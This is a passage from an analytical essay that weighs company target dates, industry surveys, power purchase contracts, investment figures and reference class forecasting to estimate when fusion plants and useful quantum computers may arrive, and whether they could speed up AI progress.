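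The objection is weaker for fusion because the only full test of a power plant is to build it and run it for years, while an evaluator can score thousands of circuits in a day. It is still reasonable because a capable AI could choose a design with fewer unknowns or direct robots that build more quickly. Either would increase the share of the project that AI speeds up, and the table shows how much that share matters.

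But the same AI would also improve the alternatives. An AI that could invent a quantum training algorithm could also look for a better classical one that runs on existing chips, and if it could design a cheap fusion plant, it could probably design cheaper solar farms, batteries and fission reactors. Fusion and quantum computing would speed up AI only if AI improved them more than it improved the alternatives.

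The order of events also matters. Suppose an AI system designs a practical fusion plant in 2031 and the first one opens in 2035. Developers will have trained that system with power from existing sources such as gas, solar and fission, so fusion can't have contributed to its abilities. The plant would be a result of AI progress. It could contribute to later progress if, by 2035, AI needed more electricity than other sources could supply. A quantum computer could contribute sooner, because a new algorithm might run on a machine that had already been built.

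## What past forecasts, contracts and investment show about the dates

Most of the dates for fusion plants and quantum computers come from the companies building them. These companies know their machines better than anyone else, but they also need to raise money, and few investors will wait until 2050 for a plant. People who expect the machines to arrive early usually cite the developers' own targets, industry surveys, contracts to buy fusion power, and the amount of money invested.

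### Target dates and what happened

| Promise | Year made | Date promised | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITER: first plasma | 2006 | 2016 | Now 2034, with a more complete machine |
| National Ignition Facility: gain above 1 | 2009 | 2012 | Achieved in December 2022 |
| Google: beat classical computers at one task | 2017 | 2017 | Achieved in 2019, though classical computers later caught up |
| MIT and Commonwealth Fusion Systems: large high-field magnet | 2018 | 2021 | Met |
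| MIT and Commonwealth Fusion Systems: fusion power plant | 2018 | 2033 | Open |
| Commonwealth Fusion Systems: SPARC running | 2020 | 2025 | Now 2027 |
| IBM: chip with 1,121 qubits | 2020 | 2023 | Met |
| Helion: net electricity from Polaris | 2021 | 2024 | Not achieved; Helion changed the goal |
| Google: useful error-corrected quantum computer | 2021 | 2029 | Open |
| Ontario Power Generation: small fission reactor | 2021 | 2028 | Later than October 2030 |
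| IBM: more than 4,000 qubits | 2022 | 2025 | Dropped in favour of smaller, more accurate chips |

Developers mostly met their targets for individual components. IBM promised chips with 127, 433 and 1,121 qubits for 2021, 2022 and 2023 and delivered all three on time. In March 2018 the founders of Commonwealth Fusion Systems expected to develop their magnets within three years (MIT News, *MIT and newly formed company launch novel approach to fusion power*). A large test magnet reached 20 tesla in September 2021 (OODA Loop, *Commonwealth Fusion installs first of 18 magnets in SPARC reactor*), so the hardest part of the design was about six months late. Engineers can test a magnet or a chip on its own and try again if it fails, whereas most of the missed targets required a whole new machine to work.

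ITER has slipped the furthest. Its managers moved first plasma from 2016 to 2019, then to 2020, 2025 and 2034, according to Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike*. Physics World also reported that independent assessors doubted the 2025 date when managers chose it. The latest delay is smaller than it looks because the 2025 plan was for a brief, low-energy test of little scientific value, while the 2034 plan is for real research, as Barabaschi (2024) explains in *The ITER Project*. Experiments with deuterium and tritium give a fairer comparison, and ITER (2024) moved those from 2035 to 2039. The expected wait for them fell by four years over eight years, from 19 years in 2016 to 15 in 2024.

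SPARC is about two years late. Nuclear News' *A closer look at SPARC's burning plasma ambitions* (2020) gave 2025 as SPARC's starting date. The machine was roughly 70% complete in January 2026, according to the company's marketing chief in Los Angeles Times' *The 'Power Move'* (2026), and about 80% complete in late July, as Proctor reported. At that pace, builders would finish around September 2027. The percentages are rounded, so the date is approximate, but it would leave little time to test the complete machine before the end of 2027.

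The company has not changed its date for a power plant despite this delay. The original plan left eight years between SPARC in 2025 and a plant in 2033. The current plan leaves about six, even though the planned plant has grown from 200 MW to 400 MW. Luce, a scientist at ITER, called even the original plan "very ambitious, if not overly ambitious" in Staedter's *Fifteen years to a fusion power plant might be a reach*.

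New power plants can run late even when their physics is well understood. Ontario Power Generation is building the first BWRX-300, a small fission reactor that uses ordinary boiling-water technology. In 2021 the company thought it could finish as early as 2028, and it later set a date of October 2030. In November 2026 it said it would miss that date too and gave no new one, according to The Vanguard USA's *OPG* (2026). The company attributes the delay to continuing engineering work on a first-of-a-kind design. A first fusion plant will have the same problem, and its physics will also be new.

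### The industry survey

The Fusion Industry Association, a trade group, surveys fusion companies every year. In 2026, 71% of them expected a fusion plant to deliver power to the grid "by the 2030s", according to World Nuclear News' *Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says* (2026).

The survey's respondents work for companies trying to build fusion plants. Someone who thinks fusion is 50 years away is unlikely to found such a company, and companies that give up stop answering. Three withdrew before the 2026 survey (Davis, 2026, *Record $4.48bn funding boomtime for fusion industry*). Companies can take part without belonging to the association, but 29 of the 33 in the 2022 survey were members, Nuclear Engineering International reported. The association's chief executive describes its work as advocacy and education (Holland, 2024, *The Global Fusion Industry*).

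Fusion companies seem more optimistic about their own projects than about the industry as a whole. In the Fusion Industry Association's *The global fusion industry in 2025* (2025), 31 of 41 companies (76%) expected to deliver power to the grid themselves by 2035, but only 24 of 45 (53%) expected anyone to do so by then. The second share should be at least as high as the first, since a company that expects to deliver power by 2035 should also expect that someone will. Different companies answered the two questions, which could explain part of the gap, but the lower figure is probably the better guide.

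It is hard to tell whether confidence is rising or falling. Physics World's *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* (2026) concludes that it has grown, because just over two-thirds of companies chose the 2030s in 2021, compared with 71% in 2026. The 2021 figure apparently leaves out companies that expected power even sooner. The Engineer's *Investment increases in global fusion industry* gives 83% for 2021 and 93% for 2022. The share was still 84% in 2025, so 71% looks like a sharp fall. But the 2025 figure counts only the 45 companies that answered the question. It would be 72% of all 53 companies in the survey, and if the association calculated the 2026 figure that way, the share barely changed between 2025 and 2026.

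### What a purchase contract commits a buyer to

World Nuclear News reports that five fusion companies have a contract or similar commitment from a customer. In a typical power purchase agreement, the buyer promises to pay a set price for each megawatt-hour the plant delivers, often for 10 to 20 years. The buyer normally pays nothing until the plant delivers power, and can usually leave the contract if the plant is too late.

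This can make signing very cheap. Google, for example, has agreed to buy 200 MW from the ARC plant. If the price is $100 per MWh, other electricity costs $60, and ARC runs 75% of the time, Google would receive 1.3 TWh a year and pay $53 million more than for ordinary power. If ARC has a 30% chance of ever running, the expected extra cost is about $16 million a year, starting in the 2030s. Google spends tens of billions of dollars a year on data centres. It also owns shares in Commonwealth Fusion Systems, and having a famous customer makes those shares more valuable.

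Helion's agreement with Microsoft is binding, and Helion risks financial penalties if it is late, according to Realtid. That makes the 2028 date somewhat more credible than a date in a press release, but penalties are a weaker threat to a startup than to a utility. Helion may have little money left to pay them if its machine never works, and investors will probably be happy to cover them if it works two years late.

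A large non-refundable advance payment would be much better evidence. So would a data centre with no other source of power, because its owner would lose a lot of money if the fusion plant opened late.

### Why investors can back an unlikely success

Fusion companies raised $4.48 billion in the 12 months to July 2026, the highest total since the association's survey began. This was 69% higher than a year earlier, but for the first time the total included money raised by companies preparing to go public, according to CleanTech Alliance's *The 2026 Global Fusion Industry Report* (2026). Some news reports, including Realtid's, wrongly give $4.48 billion as the figure for calendar year 2025. The data company PitchBook puts investment in fusion startups that year at $3.3 billion, according to TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026).

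Investors don't need to think success is likely. Investors valued Helion at $15.5 billion in June 2026. Suppose the company will be worth $500 billion in ten years if its technology succeeds, and nothing if it fails. An investor who wants an average return of 15% a year needs the money to grow about fourfold, so the company's expected value in ten years must be at least $63 billion:

break-even chance of success = 63 / 500 = about 13%

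If success would make Helion worth $1 trillion, a 6% chance of success would be enough. The real threshold would be somewhat higher, because Helion will probably issue more shares, making each existing share a smaller part of the company.

The price is also weak evidence of timing. If success took 15 years instead of ten, the break-even chance would rise to 25%, so an investor who sees a 13% chance of success by 2036 could pay the same price as one who sees a 25% chance by 2041. Either might also plan to sell the shares long before a plant opens.

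More money makes success more likely because it pays for engineers and prototypes, but developers have also raised their estimates of what they still need. In 2025 the median company expected to need about $700 million more for its first plant. A year later the median was $1.2 billion, according to SolarQuarter's *Private Fusion Industry Reaches $14.24 Billion Investment Milestone* (2026). Different companies may have answered each year, but the survey provides no evidence that a record year of investment brought the typical company closer to paying for a plant.

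### Forecasts from outside the companies

Steven Cowley, director of the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, told the Financial Times he was confident that a pilot plant could produce net electricity by the late 2030s. TechSpot reports that he expects early plants to need about ten years of testing and thinks a commercial reactor is more likely around mid-century. Alain Bécoulet, ITER's chief scientist, expects experimental machines to produce substantial fusion power within a decade, but perhaps for only 20 seconds at a time.

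Both men work on publicly funded research, so they may be used to slower schedules than a well-financed company needs. The US energy secretary, Chris Wright, was more optimistic in September 2025, when he expected fusion on the grid in "eight to 15 years", or between 2033 and 2040 (quoted in Improve the News' *Will Commercial Fusion Energy Reach the Grid*). Even his range starts at about the date when Commonwealth Fusion Systems hopes to open ARC. When Heatmap asked dozens of climate experts which clean technologies were furthest from widespread use, about two in five named fusion, by far the most common answer.

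For quantum computing, the best outside forecasts are about code-breaking. Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* surveyed 26 experts on when a quantum computer could break today's standard encryption. On average, the experts gave a 28% to 49% chance within ten years and a 51% to 70% chance within 15. Each average is a range because it depends on how one interprets the experts' answers, as PostQuantum explains.

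Some companies promise suitable machines well before then. In June 2025 IonQ published a roadmap to about two million physical qubits and 40,000 to 80,000 logical qubits by 2030, which would be more than enough on current estimates. IBM's Blue Jay, due in 2033, would come close. The experts gave less than even odds for 2035 across all developers, so they seem to expect such machines to arrive late or fall short of their specifications.

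These forecasts have become more optimistic. The average chance within ten years was 27% in the 2022 survey and 31% in 2023, according to Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2023* (2023), though the surveys averaged the answers in different ways. Some increase is natural because the ten-year window ends a year later each time. But the estimated number of physical qubits required has also fallen. One widely cited estimate was 20 million, according to HSBC's *Increasing focus on quantum timelines demands a disciplined response*, and in 2025 Craig Gidney of Google reduced it to under a million. A quantum target can therefore become easier to reach without any improvement in hardware, which has no obvious parallel in fusion.

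The survey isn't fully independent either. Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* (2024) discloses that Mosca and Piani work for evolutionQ, which sells protection against quantum code-breaking. Many of the experts help develop or sell quantum computers.

### Turning a target date into probabilities

Planners can use a record of past delays to turn a company's target date into a rough set of probabilities, a method called reference class forecasting. For each comparable project, they divide the time it took by the time its developers promised. A ratio of 2 means the project took twice as long as promised.

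Six of the promises in the table resemble ARC fairly closely, because engineers had to build new fusion or fission hardware:

- the Commonwealth Fusion Systems magnet: 1.2
- the Ontario fission reactor: at least 1.3
- SPARC: at least 1.4
- net electricity from Polaris: at least 1.6
- ITER's first plasma: 2.8, on the current schedule
- the National Ignition Facility: about 4

Suppose the company's "early 2030s" means that ARC will open by the end of 2032, six years from now. To open by the end of 2035 it can take nine years, a ratio of 1.5. Three of the six projects are within that limit so far. With so few cases, it is sensible to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so that a short record never produces a probability of 0% or 100%:

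chance = (projects within the limit + 1) / (all projects + 2)

For 2035, that gives 4/8, or 50%. But the Ontario reactor, SPARC and Polaris are unfinished, so their ratios could still grow. The last column below shows the result if all three end up as late as ITER.

| ARC opens by the end of | Highest ratio allowed | Chance with today's ratios | Chance if the three end up as late as ITER |
|---|---|---|---|
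| 2032 | 1.0 | 13% | 13% |
| 2035 | 1.5 | 50% | 25% |
| 2040 | 2.3 | 63% | 25% |
| 2045 | 3.2 | 75% | 75% |

These figures assume that the company will eventually finish ARC, but some developers give up. The Japanese company NEC recently abandoned its eight-qubit quantum computer, 27 years after it made the first superconducting qubit, according to Okdiario's *IBM, Oak Ridge y AMD estrenan una plataforma con 120 qubits*. If ARC has a 70% chance of ever opening, its chance of opening falls to 18–35% by 2035 and 18–44% by 2040.

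The results depend heavily on which projects and milestones are counted. Adding IBM's 1,121-qubit chip, which arrived on time, would raise the first row from 13% to 22%, although a chip has little in common with a power plant. Replacing ITER's first plasma with its deuterium–tritium experiments would lower ITER's ratio from 2.8 to 1.2. The record comes mostly from years when AI gave engineers little help, so future delays could be shorter.

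SPARC will soon provide better evidence. If it starts in 2027 and passes a gain of 1 within a year or so, the company will have built a complete fusion machine at most a few years late, and a 2035 date for ARC will look more plausible. If SPARC slips to 2029, its ratio will rise to about 1.8, and an early-2030s date for ARC will be very hard to defend.
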